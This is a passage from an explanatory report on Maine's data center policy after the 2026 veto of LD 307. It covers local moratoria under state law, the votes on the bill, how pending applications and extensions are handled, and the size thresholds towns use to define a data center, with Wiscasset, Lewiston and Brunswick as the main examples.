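# Maine's local data center moratoria and state advisory council after the 2026 veto

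## The statewide pause that failed in April 2026

In April 2026 the Maine Legislature passed LD 307, a bill to pause the development of large data centers across the state. It would have made Maine the first US state with such a pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In place of a statewide pause, towns and cities have adopted moratoria, which temporarily halt accepting, processing or approving permits for a kind of development. Mills also created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, which is studying the subject and must report by January 29, 2027. New York became the first state with a pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

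### Data centers, megawatts and town government

A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data. Data centers have run ordinary online services for decades, but training AI models and running them for millions of users takes much more computing, so developers now want larger sites. The Bangor Daily News (2025) attributed the expected jump in demand to services like ChatGPT. The computers need electricity around the clock and give off heat, which many sites remove with water. Data centers could use more than a ninth of all US electricity by 2028, according to a Department of Energy forecast that Lewiston's Sun Journal cited during the debate over the bill.

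A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity. A "20-megawatt data center" can draw at most about 20 MW. Maine has little experience with data centers that large. In December 2025 it had eight small ones, according to an industry database cited by The Maine Monitor. The Daily Yonder reported in *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026) that the developer of a site at the former Loring Air Force Base, in the far north, planned to open with 2 MW and thought it could reach 26 MW within a couple of years.

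Who decides whether a Maine community takes a data center depends partly on how the community governs itself. Cities and some towns elect a council, which passes ordinances. Other towns elect a select board to run their affairs, but voters act as the legislature at a town meeting, held in a hall or at the polls. In Wiscasset, one of these towns, the board can decide whether to hear a developer out, but rezoning, tax agreements, bonds and long-term contracts need approval at a town meeting, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Pause proposed*. The board also approves the warrant, which lists the questions voters will decide. It approved one in September 2026 for the November ballot, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Temp bans, other questions head to November ballot*.

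### Wiscasset and Lewiston

Wiscasset, a coastal town of about 4,000 people, owns some 300 acres beside the closed Maine Yankee nuclear plant, where the substation and high-voltage lines remain. On November 7, 2024, Fred Robinson, then at the energy company BayWa r.e., wrote to the town's economic development director, Aaron Chrostowsky, to suggest AI data centers in the area. By the following May, the two were discussing a site that would use about 7,500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of roughly 860 MW. Chrostowsky calculated that this was 60 percent of the 12,500 gigawatt-hours Maine generates annually.

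Chrostowsky asked who would pay for new transmission lines, and Robinson answered that the facility would. In June the town's attorney warned that the existing lines probably could not carry the load. The town released these emails in August 2026, and the Boothbay Register's *Unredacted NDA names Wiscasset’s data center inquirer* quotes them at length.

Residents knew nothing of this until September 2025, when the plan became public as a $5 billion project covering about 200 of the 300 acres. Even then they could not learn how much electricity or water it would use. On August 19 the town manager had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that barred the town for a year from naming the company or releasing technical details. In The Daily Yonder's *How a data center derailed $240,000 for affordable housing in rural Maine* (2026), Chrostowsky said the town signed to see the other side's finances.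 Such agreements are common in data center talks nationally, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

The NDA explains only part of the silence, because talks had gone on for nine months before anyone signed it. During that time, Lincoln County withdrew $240,000 in federal money it had awarded for a housing study on the same land, because the town was exploring a data center there instead. The Daily Yonder found from public records that the withdrawal also happened out of public view.

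On November 4, 2025, the select board voted 5–0 to stop reviewing proposals for tax-acquired town land until it had a process for judging them. Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board nods proposal pause, 5-0* reports that the chair confirmed the pause covered the data center site. The developer did not return after the vote.

Board members reject the charge of secrecy. Sarah Whitfield, who had chaired the board, said in July 2026 that it had met once with the interested party, received no proposal and made no decision out of public view. In a statement that Wiscasset Newspaper's *Simmons* prints in full, she also denied that the board had ever discussed spending the housing money on anything else. Her account of the meetings and votes may well be right, but the county had written to the board about the data center in March 2025, six months before residents heard of it, and Chrostowsky had been corresponding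 with Robinson for even longer. When the NDA expired, Chrostowsky said he did not foresee a data center "ever being built there."

Lewiston's proposal was far smaller and got further. MillCompute, working with the local developer Bill Johnson, wanted to put a $300 million AI data center in Bates Mill No. 3, an empty building in a historic downtown complex. The first phase would have drawn 24 MW. The draft agreement, attached to Lewiston City Council's *Order, Approving the Joint Development Agreement with MillCompute LLC* (2025), would also have given the company exclusive rights to develop up to 125 MW on city-controlled property in the complex for 20 years. Neither side could have announced the project without the other's written approval, though the city could have released what the state's public records law required.

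The city administrator, Bryan Kaenrath, signed a non-binding letter of intent on June 5, 2025. The Maine Monitor's *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in 6 days* quotes Kaenrath as saying the developer had asked for confidentiality for competitive reasons. Councilors heard about the concept behind closed doors that spring but said they saw no details until November, and the public got the details six days before the December 16 vote.

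Kaenrath called that sequence typical for development projects. It left almost no time to defend the agreement's terms. The city would have returned 90 percent of the building's property tax to the developer for ten years and 85 percent for the next ten. It expected the data center to employ about 30 people in a building where a bank's call center had once employed more than 1,000. Councilor Scott Harriman received over 100 emails and calls, only one of them favorable. The council unanimously rejected the agreement. Some of the objection was to the timetable. The Sun Journal reported that Councilor Josh Nagine complained of "no window to get any community buy-in."

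### What LD 307 would have done

LD 307 entered the Legislature in January 2025 as a concept draft, a placeholder for text to be written later. On February 12, 2026, its sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, a Freeport Democrat and House chair of the energy committee, proposed adding a moratorium lasting until July 1, 2028. The committee split over the bill, and the version that went to the floor in March would have ended the pause eight months earlier.

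The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred municipalities, state agencies and quasi-independent state entities from accepting an application for a data center "with a load of 20 megawatts or more" before November 1, 2027. It would also have barred them from issuing any permit, certificate or other approval for such a center's development, construction or operation before that date. The definition covered any facility, freestanding or inside a larger structure, that primarily contains equipment to process, store and transmit digital information and uses environmental controls to keep the equipment running properly. The pause would have applied to Lewiston's 24 MW first phase. Based on the generation figure in the Wiscasset emails, a site drawing 20 MW all year would use about 1.4 percent of the electricity Maine produces.

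The word "operation" affected projects already under way. Tony McDonald, the developer of a proposed data center in Jay, told the Sun Journal that he had every permit he needed to start building but still lacked others he would need after construction.

The bill had no emergency preamble, the text that lets a Maine law take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber approve. It would therefore have taken effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourned, around the end of July 2026, and the pause would have lasted about 15 months. The bill would not have revoked approvals granted before it took effect.

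LD 307 would also have created a Maine Data Center Coordination Council to study data centers during the pause. The council would have had 14 members (press accounts gave 13), with the commissioner of energy resources or a designee as chair. Six of the other seats would have gone to the leaders of state bodies, including the Public Advocate and the chair of the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electric utilities and their rates. Three would have gone to utilities, and one each to the Maine Municipal Association, the Wabanaki Alliance, an environmental group and a labor organization.

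Much of the council's work would have concerned electricity demand forecasts, grid reliability, and ways to keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' bills. It would also have examined water use and emissions, written guidance for towns, and considered the use of nondisclosure agreements, which were already contentious in Wiscasset. Its report would have been due on February 1, 2027, after at least five meetings and public comment on the draft findings. That would have left the next Legislature nine months to write rules before the pause ended.

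### The votes

The bill won a majority at every stage and never came near two-thirds. LegiScan's *ME LD307*, a bill-tracking record, has the full sequence, of which these are the main roll calls:

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Question | Yes–No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | House | Accept the committee's amended bill | 80–62 | Passed |
| April 6 | House | Add an exemption process | 29–115 | Failed |
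| April 8 | Senate | Accept the committee's amended bill | 21–14 | Passed |
| April 8 | House | Enact | 83–66 | Passed |
| April 14 | House | Enact, after a funding change | 79–62 | Passed |
| April 14 | Senate | Enact | 21–13 | Passed |
| April 29 | House | Override the veto | 72–65 | Failed |

The House voted on enactment twice because an April 13 amendment moved the Coordination Council's $95,000 cost from the state's general fund to the Public Utilities Commission, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026). The amendment did not change the pause. The Maine Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026) is the official record of final passage.

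Supporters argued on the floor that data centers elsewhere had raised electricity costs and used large amounts of water, and that Maine should have rules in place before data centers were built there. Sachs called the bill a "thoughtful, pragmatic pause." Opponents talked about jobs and tax revenue, especially in former mill towns. "This is all about jobs for me," said Representative Steven Foster, a Republican from Dexter.

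The House probably decided the bill's fate on April 6, when it rejected an amendment to create an exemption process. Mills had asked for an exemption that would let the Jay project go ahead, and Sachs herself moved the amendment. Under the version costed in the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"*, the Public Utilities Commission would have reviewed the projects that applied. Only 29 members voted for the amendment. Later that day the House backed the bill itself by 82 to 62. Even if all 62 opponents of the bill also opposed the exemption, about 50 of the bill's 82 supporters must have voted against it too.

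### The veto and the failed override

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24. She wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states, and she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the $550 million project at Jay's former paper mill. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by her office, explains that the mill's closure in 2023 had hurt the town badly, earlier plans for the site had failed, and the new project had strong local support.

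Sachs called the veto "simply wrong." She pointed out in Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor’s decision to veto bill* that the governor's own AI task force had recommended a playbook for responding to data center projects, which she thought the bill would have supplied. The libertarian group Americans for Prosperity welcomed the veto as a sign that Maine was open for business, as Budion reported in *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Legislators in at least a dozen states had introduced similar bills, but none outside Maine had passed even one chamber, according to AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor*.

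The House voted on the veto on April 29. An override needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, which that day meant 92 in the House. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) records 72 votes for an override and 65 against. Even if the 13 members who did not vote had all voted yes, the count would have been 85 out of 150, short of the 100 required. The bill died without an override vote in the Senate.

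The debate had lasted more than an hour. Sachs said Mills had given up protection for 1.4 million residents in exchange for one project that promised 100 jobs without proof. Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican from Winter Harbor, argued that data centers mattered to national security as well as the economy. Mills signed the order creating the Advisory Council the same day, Budion reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (2026).

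### LD 713 and the turn to the towns

A second data center bill, LD 713, did become law. Mills signed it on April 23, according to Maine Senate Democrats' *Sen. Grohoski champions new Maine law excluding data centers from tax exemption* (2026), and announced the signing the next day together with the veto. Her office described the law as excluding data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. The law itself names two, the Business Equipment Tax Exemption and the Dirigo business incentives program, and applies to data centers that begin operations on or after August 1, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026).

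The equipment exemption matters because much of a data center's value is in its machines. It frees most business equipment from local property tax, and the state reimburses the municipality for half of the lost revenue. Lewiston's staff had assumed that most of MillCompute's equipment would qualify. They expected the city to receive $798,250 a year in the first decade, including $465,000 from that reimbursement.

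LD 713 left unchanged the other half of the Lewiston deal, the agreement to return property tax on the building. It required the Department of Economic and Community Development to study what further incentives data centers could claim under existing law, with a report due on November 4, 2026.

LD 713 does not affect whether a town must process a data center application. After the statewide pause failed, that depended on local ordinances. Sachs thought the lack of a statewide approach was unfortunate and urged municipalities to consider their own moratoria. In a May 19 interview for Budion's *Local officials look to pause data center development after state moratorium veto* (2026), she said towns "definitely should start looking at their own ordinances" and decide whether they wanted data centers at all.

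## How a municipal moratorium works under Maine law

A moratorium is a kind of ordinance, so the power to pause data centers in a Maine municipality belongs to whoever can pass its ordinances. That is the council in Bangor and the voters in Wiscasset. The state's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires approval by a "municipal legislative body."

Maine municipalities could adopt moratoria before LD 307 and still can after the veto. Since 1969 they have had home rule, the authority to pass ordinances on most subjects without specific permission from the state. *Model Aquaculture Development Moratorium* (Dixon and Kallin, 2022) explains what home rule means for towns that want to pause large fish farms. Courts presume that a local ordinance is valid, and anyone challenging it has to prove otherwise.

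A state permit may not help the developer either. In 2020 Maine's highest court found that state law did not override South Portland's ban on loading crude oil onto ships, although a pipeline company held a state license for its terminal there. The court reasoned that the license allowed the activity but did not require it, so the company could comply with both the license and the ban. The state oil law also expressly preserved local police powers. Maine's air quality and natural resources laws preserve local authority too, so permits under those laws probably would not exempt a data center developer from a local moratorium.

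### What the municipality has to find

Section 4356 of Title 30-A of the state statutes sets the conditions for any municipal moratorium on processing or issuing development permits or licenses (Maine Legislature's *Moratoria*). The municipality must need the moratorium for at least one of two reasons.

One ground for a moratorium is preventing a shortage or overburden of public facilities that would otherwise occur during the moratorium, or that is reasonably foreseeable from "any proposed or anticipated development." A town could make this case about its water supply or sewage plant. The case is harder to make for the electric grid, because section 4356 does not define public facilities and private companies own most of Maine's power lines.

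The other reason a town can give is that its plans and ordinances, together with other applicable laws, cannot prevent serious public harm from the development. This fits data centers better, since few Maine towns had written rules for them. Bangor relied on this reason, according to the online inventory *Maine Moratoria* (2026). In WABI's *Bangor passes 180-day moratorium on data center development* (2026), city spokesperson Susan Faloon said the pressure to build data centers was "unanticipated" and existing standards did not adequately address their infrastructure demands or their effects on neighbors.

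A moratorium must have a definite term of no more than 180 days. The municipality may extend it for additional 180-day periods if it finds that the original problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress toward solving it. Section 4356 puts no limit on the number of extensions. In a town meeting town, voters must approve the original moratorium, but the select board can extend it without another vote after giving notice and holding a hearing.

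*Understanding Moratoriums* (2023), a guide by the Maine law firm Rudman Winchell, warns that a local charter may set a shorter limit and advises towns to support their findings with evidence.

### How quickly a council or a town meeting can act

A moratorium generally has to go through the same steps as any other ordinance, and Rudman Winchell recommends at least one public hearing before the vote. The process can take a council a few weeks. Scarborough's charter process required two readings, and the council took up its proposal on May 20, 2026, and adopted it on June 3. In Westbrook, a council committee sent the proposal forward on May 18, but it still needed approval from the full council and the planning board, Budion reported.

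The state definition also allows a municipality to adopt a moratorium on an emergency basis, with immediate effect. Sanford's council unanimously approved a 91-day emergency moratorium on May 19, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Sanford imposes emergency data center moratorium, halting Mousam River project* (2026). Windham's council paused major projects around Highland Lake in September 2017 over water quality, then extended the pause by emergency ordinance in February 2018 under a charter provision that let it skip the usual notice, according to a State of Maine court record.

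Adopting a moratorium takes longer under town meeting government. The timetable in Wiscasset Newspaper's *Wiscasset selectman suggests town vote on temp ban on data centers* runs 11 weeks from the first discussion to a decision. Selectman Heather Jones's proposal went to the board on August 18, 2026. The town would post it for comment and hold a hearing on September 1, after which the board could certify it for the November 3 ballot. A second hearing had to be held at least ten days before the vote.

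A special town meeting can shorten the wait for a vote. Dixfield scheduled one for its data center question, while Bethel's select board chose the November ballot, the Bangor Daily News reported. In an earlier dispute over a proposed store, Lincolnville's select board voted on October 23 to proceed with a moratorium, and residents were to vote seven weeks later, on December 11, after a planning board hearing on November 29, according to PenBay Pilot's *Lincolnville Planning Board to hold public hearing on major nonresidential development moratorium*.

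Those weeks give a developer time to file an application before the moratorium exists.

### Applications already filed

Filing early does not by itself protect a developer from a new ordinance. Under section 302 of Title 1, a new ordinance does not affect proceedings that are pending when it passes, but an application becomes pending only after the reviewing authority has conducted "at least one substantive review" of whether it meets the review criteria and other legal requirements (Maine Legislature's *Construction and effect of repealing and amending Acts*).

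The state's highest court applied this rule strictly on March 10, 2026, a few weeks before the wave of data center moratoria. *Shark Tank Strategies, LLC et al. v. Town of Scarborough* (opinion by Connors, 2026) concerned two companies that applied in August 2024 to grow medical cannabis. Fire, police and planning staff reviewed the applications. On September 4, the town council voted to require 1,000 feet between such facilities and homes, a distance the companies could not meet. The council held a first reading of their applications later that evening.

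The companies argued that their applications were already pending when the new setback took effect at midnight, after the first reading. The court held that the deadline was the time of the vote. It added that the companies would have lost even if the deadline had been midnight, because the first reading only gave the public notice and staff had wrongly told the council that the applications were complete. For an application to be pending, the decision-maker itself has to start judging it against the substantive criteria.

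Connors also quoted the explanation attached to the 1988 bill that added the substantive review test. Legislators intended applications that had not reached substantive review to be subject to changes in law, including "temporary and lawfully declared moratoria." A data center developer can therefore spend months talking to town staff and submit a long application, but the application is not pending until substantive review begins.

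A moratorium may apply even to a pending application. Section 302 is a rule for interpreting ordinances, and it does not control when an ordinance clearly and unequivocally applies to pending proceedings. Towns use a retroactivity clause to do this. Rudman Winchell says that how far back a clause can reach is an open question that depends on the facts, and urges caution because retroactivity affects private property rights.

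In June 2026, Scarborough adopted a 180-day data center moratorium, halting a plan that a developer had submitted in April (Cloteaux 2026, *Scarborough Town Council imposes data center moratorium*). The draft ordinance applied retroactively to April 1. But the town had already rejected the application as incomplete, according to Central Maine. If officials had not begun a substantive review, the moratorium would have applied to the project even without the retroactivity clause.

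A developer's legal position improves with final approval and again once construction begins. Vested rights protect a developer's ability to proceed under the old rules after an ordinance changes. According to the explanation attached to the Maine Legislature's *LD 1182*, the state's highest court held in a 1988 case about Portland's waterfront that applications under review when an ordinance was proposed had no vested rights unless they received final approval before it passed. A local zoning code in ZoningHub's *Vested Rights When Ordinance is Amended* protects a project once substantial, lawful construction has begun under valid permits. For applications still in progress, protection under that code depends on the substantive review process.

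Legislators have considered giving applicants more protection. A committee amendment to a bill on vested rights would have limited retroactive ordinances, but only for applications that propose housing (Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to S.P. 331, L.D. 772*), so it would not have helped data centers.

### Brunswick's ordinance, clause by clause

Brunswick's moratorium is closely related to others in the state. Brunswick and Westbrook use the same law firm, and Brunswick officials looked at Westbrook's draft while preparing their own. "We towns stick together if we can," Deb Young, Brunswick's communications director, told Central Maine. Dixfield got its text from its lawyers, and the Bangor Daily News found that the language matched Brunswick's.

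A moratorium ordinance begins with findings because section 4356 requires them. Westbrook's draft described current land use rules as "inadequate to prevent the serious public harm" that data centers might cause, a phrase copied almost word for word from the statute. Brunswick's draft used much of the same language. Westbrook's draft then listed the harms as heavy water and electricity use, noise, light pollution and effects on the surrounding environment.

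The ordinance has to define what it pauses. Rudman Winchell advises towns to write this definition carefully because one that is too broad can have unintended consequences. Brunswick took its definition of a data center from LD 307 but set a much lower size threshold. Town Manager Julia Henze said the draft's threshold was meant to protect a small data center that already operated in Brunswick without trouble.

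During the moratorium, Brunswick will not process applications or permit requests for new or expanded data centers above the threshold, the Portland Press Herald reported. Because the pause covers expansions, an existing business can keep running but might not be able to grow. Westbrook's draft also barred the city from accepting applications.

Brunswick's moratorium lasts the full 180 days, but many Maine moratoria can end earlier. The Town of Durham's *Moratorium Ordinance* (2024), which paused battery storage projects, was to last 180 days or until the town adopted new land use regulations, whichever came first. Bucksport's data center pause can also end early if the town updates its rules, according to Walztoni's *Bucksport approves temporary data center ban* (2026).

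Brunswick's draft was retroactive, unlike Westbrook's. Lawyers can write a retroactivity clause as they did, for example, in Durham's moratorium on battery storage, which applies "Notwithstanding 1 M.R.S. § 302" to any application filed on or after September 4, 2024. The town used the quoted words to make clear to courts that it meant to displace the ordinary rule on pending proceedings. Residents adopted the ordinance at a special town meeting that November, so the clause covered more than two months of earlier filings (Town of Durham's *2024 Special Town Meeting Minutes* (2024)). The Town of Starks' *Moratorium Ordinance*, also on battery storage, has the same sentence with a different date.

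An extension clause usually restates section 4356. Wiscasset's data center draft would let the select board add "one or more terms of not more than 180 days" if the need still exists and the town is making reasonable progress. Brunswick has a town council, so the council would decide on any extension there. Rudman Winchell's list of what goes in a moratorium ordinance also includes enforcement provisions, the legal authority for the ordinance and a clear effective date.

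A small town that copies existing moratorium language gets tested wording without paying a lawyer to draft it from scratch. The risk is that the copied findings won't fit the town. Dixon and Kallin told towns using their fish farm model to revise its findings to fit local circumstances. Dixfield could reuse a definition from Brunswick unchanged, for example, but not evidence about Brunswick's water system.

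### Counting 180 days

Suppose a town adopted a moratorium on November 3, 2026, the day voters in eight Maine towns approved data center bans (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). The moratorium took effect immediately, and the select board now wants to extend it. Section 4356 requires notice and a hearing but does not set the number of days between them, so the notice and hearing dates below follow the spacing that Dover-Foxcroft's board used for an extension in 2018.

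| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2026 | Voters adopt the moratorium |
| March 31, 2027 | Select board signs the notice of a hearing |
| April 21, 2027 | Board holds the hearing, makes the two findings and votes to extend |
| May 2, 2027 | First 180 days end |
| October 29, 2027 | Second 180 days end |
| April 26, 2028 | Third 180 days end, if the board extends again |

With one extension, the local pause would end three days before the November 1, 2027 date in LD 307.

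At the April hearing, the board has to show that the problem still exists and that there has been reasonable progress. The first is easy to show if the town still has no data center rules. The statute does not define reasonable progress, but minutes of committee meetings, a draft ordinance and a date for a vote would be useful evidence. The Advisory Council's report is due on January 29, 2027, 93 days before the first term ends. A town that only waited for the report would have a weaker case than one that used the time to write rules.

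Even a diligent town may need the extension, because six months is a short time to revise an ordinance. Wiscasset planned for staff to work with the planning board on the changes, take them through select board meetings and then put a final draft to the voters at another town meeting.

A retroactive moratorium can also start its 180 days before the town votes, which leaves the town less time afterward. Lincolnville's 180 days were to run from November 13, four weeks before its vote, the PenBay Pilot reported. The *Model moratorium industrial scale aquaculture development* (2022), which accompanied Dixon and Kallin's memo, anticipated that the town would finish its study within 180 days of a "Date of Applicability."

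Published end dates are not always reliable, so a developer planning when to file would need to check the ordinance itself. Bangor's council voted on April 13, and 180 days from then is October 10, but *Maine Moratoria* gives August 9 as the repeal date in the ordinance. For Sanford's 91-day pause, the Portland Press Herald reported an end date of August 12 and Budion reported August 21, while counting from the vote gives August 18.

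### A pause where nobody has applied

Many of the municipalities considering moratoria had no data center proposal. Tanya Emery, advocacy manager at the Maine Municipal Association, told Central Maine that the issue was "speculative" in most communities, though she thought it better to discuss priorities and infrastructure before a developer arrived. The Portland Press Herald reported that Gorham's council voted 7–0 for a pause even though Councilor Seven Siegel said "there are no plans for any data centers right now." Westbrook's mayor, David Morse, also acknowledged that nobody had proposed one there, according to Mainebiz's *Westbrook to seek temporary ban on data centers*.

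Such a town can more easily show the need that section 4356 requires by arguing that its rules are inadequate than by arguing that its facilities would be overburdened. The overburdened-facilities ground covers "anticipated" as well as proposed development, but the town must still anticipate some development. That would be difficult for Dover-Foxcroft. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the town considered a six-month ban despite low odds that anyone would build there. To argue that its rules are inadequate, a town needs to show that its ordinances could not prevent serious harm from a data center, which it can do from the text of the ordinances. Dixon and Kallin thought a town with no rules on fish farms could probably make at least one of the required findings.

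The courts have also made moratoria hard to challenge. In *Tisei v. Town of Ogunquit* (McKusick 1985), the state's highest court vacated a lower court's judgment that Ogunquit's temporary moratorium on development was unconstitutional. Dixon and Kallin explain that, under the test in that case, a challenger has to prove that no set of facts could justify the ordinance.

*Tisei* is not fully decisive, because it dealt with the constitution and came before the current text of section 4356. A court could hold that meeting the statute's necessity requirement takes more than a merely possible justification, which is a good reason to follow Rudman Winchell's advice about evidence. Still, a town with no data center standards and some facts about its water, roads and noise rules would probably win. It is also less likely to be sued, since it has not turned away an applicant.

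Sanford's position was nearly the reverse. It had a large proposal before it, so the prospect of harm was concrete. But its draft described the city's existing ordinances as "a generally strong regulatory framework" that was not tailored to large data centers. A developer could quote that praise in court to argue that the ordinances were adequate, and the city would have to rely on the draft's statement that they were not tailored to large data centers.

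### Extensions without a limit

Renewals can keep a Maine moratorium in place for years, as they did in Dover-Foxcroft. In 2014 the town's residents approved a 180-day pause on private distribution corridors, including highways, pipelines and high-voltage lines. By spring 2018 the town had renewed it seven times, and the select board was preparing an eighth renewal that would run until November 21, according to the Observer's *Hearing on D-F corridor moratorium extension will be May 14*. That renewal would bring the total to about four years and five months.

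The selectmen justified the extensions by pointing to a committee that was working on a new land use ordinance, which they hoped to have ready for a November vote. The committee may have been making real progress, but to a company that wanted to build a power line, waiting four years while it met would have seemed much like a ban.

A town cannot adopt a long moratorium at the outset. Northern New England Municipal Law's *Development Projects and the Limits of Moratoria* called a proposed 24-month pause on subdivisions "laughably illegal." Four consecutive 180-day terms would last almost as long but could be lawful, because officials would have to return every six months and find, with reasons, that the problem remains and that they are making progress.

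That requirement would give a developer the best chance of challenging a string of renewals. The first extension is easy to defend because writing an ordinance takes time. By the fourth, a town with no draft would struggle to show progress. A town that has decided against data centers can avoid that risk by writing the prohibition into a permanent ordinance, as North Berwick's voters did in November 2026.

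## What counts as a data center in each pause

Several Maine moratoria define a data center much as LD 307, the vetoed bill, did, but the size thresholds differ widely. LD 307 started at 20 MW and Brunswick's moratorium starts at 1 MW, while Westbrook and Wiscasset set no minimum.

### The 20-megawatt load in LD 307

LD 307 covered any facility that "primarily contains electronic equipment used to process, store and transmit digital information" and uses environmental control equipment, such as cooling, to keep the machines running. The definition did not mention AI, so only the size threshold separated large AI projects from ordinary computing, such as storing a bank's records.

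That threshold was "a load of 20 megawatts or more." Load normally means the power a customer draws, but the Maine Legislature did not define the term in the bill or specify how to measure it. Officials would have had to apply the threshold to permit applications, often before the data center existed. In those cases they would have had to rely on a forecast of its load, and a single project can have several forecasts.

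Reports gave at least four power figures for the data center project at the former Loring Air Force Base. The developer, LiquidCool Solutions, had an agreement with the utility Versant Power for 24 MW in addition to the 2 MW already available in the building, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. The company's vice chair, Herb Zien, had said the site could grow to 50 MW. *Maine set to become first state to freeze large data center construction*, from the industry-tracking site Baxtel, listed 5 MW under construction at Loring and put the project below the threshold. The project would have been exempt if load meant the capacity under construction, but not if it meant the full 26 MW available to the company.

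Zien seems to have read the bill as a limit on growth. "We can live with that, I think," he told The County.

Cooling raises a similar problem, because developers sometimes quote only the power their computers need. A site with 18 MW of computers and 3 MW of cooling is below the threshold if only the computers are counted, but above it if cooling is included. LD 307 included cooling equipment in its definition of a data center, so the full 21 MW is the better reading. How the bill would have treated a site that generated some of its own power is less clear, because the site's load could mean all the power it used or only what it took from the grid.

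The most sensible measure would have been the whole facility's maximum power draw, as shown in its agreement with the utility, and the bill could have specified this in one more sentence. The utility has to plan for that maximum even if the customer rarely uses it.

### What 1, 20 and 100 megawatts mean

A data center that draws 1 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, or 8.76 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household electric bill. Dividing that by the kWh one home uses in a year gives the number of homes that would use the same amount of electricity.

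The number of homes a given load could supply depends heavily on how much electricity each home uses. The trade publication Capacity equated 20 MW with more than 16,000 homes, or at most 10,950 kWh per home each year. That is high for Maine, where roughly 600 kWh a month, or 7,200 a year, is closer to typical. The table uses both per-home figures, and its last column uses the estimate of Maine's annual generation from the Wiscasset emails, 12,500 gigawatt-hours.

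| Constant draw | Megawatt-hours a year | Homes at 10,950 kWh | Homes at 7,200 kWh | Share of Maine's generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 8,760 | 800 | 1,200 | 0.07% |
| 20 MW | 175,200 | 16,000 | 24,300 | 1.4% |
| 100 MW | 876,000 | 80,000 | 121,700 | 7% |

The figures in the table are upper limits, because a data center does not run at its maximum all year. One that averaged 70 percent of its maximum would use 30 percent less than the table shows.

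One megawatt is a lot of power for a small town. Wiscasset's roughly 4,000 residents occupy about 1,740 homes, assuming 2.3 people per home. If each home uses 7,200 kWh a year, together they draw an average of 1.4 MW. The project proposed in Sanford is much larger, with a low estimate of 100 MW.

Maine's existing data centers are much closer to 1 MW than to LD 307's 20 MW threshold. The largest in operation, at 340 Cumberland Avenue in Portland, is 3 MW, according to Baxtel.

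### The towns' definitions

Brunswick's draft covered data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of floor area or an electrical capacity of at least 20 MW, the state's threshold. Councilors then lowered the power threshold to 1 MW. Budion described the amended plan as covering data centers "larger than one megawatt," while the Portland Press Herald reported the adopted threshold as 1 MW or greater. "Electrical capacity" is a more practical term than "load" because an application reviewer can take it from the design.

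Sanford's draft counted a facility as a data center if it met either the same 1 MW threshold or a 10,000-square-foot threshold. Ten thousand square feet is less than a quarter of an acre, so the draft could have covered a modest building whose equipment used little power.

Westbrook defined data centers in its zoning code in 2019, before the AI boom. The City of Westbrook's *Westbrook Land Use Ordinance* describes one as a place for storing "computer systems and associated components," with telecommunications equipment as one example. The definition has no size threshold, doesn't mention cooling and doesn't require the facility to be primarily for computing, so read literally, it might cover a warehouse that stores laptops for sale.

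The 2026 draft applied to any "new, enlarged or expanded data center," regardless of its power use. Budion reported that Councilor Jennifer Munro supported a pause partly because "there's a lot happening around the word 'data center.'" The council later approved a 180-day pause, according to the Press Herald's *data center* page.

Wiscasset redrafted its definition within a week after a resident asked about it at an August meeting. The new definition, printed in Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board gets thanks for eying data center temp ban*, dropped the references to square footage and electrical capacity and kept LD 307's "primarily contains" test. It also exempted equipment that is "incidental to and used in support of a business" whose main activity is not computing services. Voters approved the moratorium 1,363–712 on November 3, according to Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026).

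| Rule | What counts | Minimum size | New or expanded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD 307 (vetoed) | Facility that primarily contains computing equipment and uses environmental controls | 20 MW load | Does not use either word |
| Brunswick moratorium | LD 307's definition | 1 MW capacity | Both |
| Sanford draft | Large-scale data centers | 10,000 square feet or 1 MW | Not specified in press accounts |
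| Westbrook draft | Data centers | None | Both |
| Westbrook zoning code (2019) | Facility used to store computer systems | None | Not a pause |
| Wiscasset August draft | Close to LD 307's definition, minus incidental equipment | None | Both |

The Wiscasset entry for expansions comes from the town's description of the ballot question, printed in Wiscasset Newspaper's *Wiscasset’s voter guide to Nov. 3 local questions* (2026).

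### Brunswick's existing data center

The small data center that Brunswick wanted to protect belongs to the internet company FirstLight. Town leaders told the Portland Press Herald that it is at Brunswick Landing and does not store AI data. It can keep operating during the pause.

How much FirstLight could add is less clear. The rule covers expanded data centers with a capacity of at least 1 MW, which most naturally means the capacity of the whole site after the expansion. If so, a site that already had 0.9 MW could not add 0.2 MW during the pause. If the 1 MW refers only to the addition, the same project could go ahead. The town could settle this by stating which capacity counts.

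LD 307 would not have applied to a center this small. For larger ones, its wording was broader than some summaries suggested. *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, described "an outright statewide moratorium on new large data centers," but the bill did not contain the word "new." It barred approvals for operation as well as development, so it could have blocked the next permit for an existing site above 20 MW, though Maine had none.

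### A hospital's or university's server room

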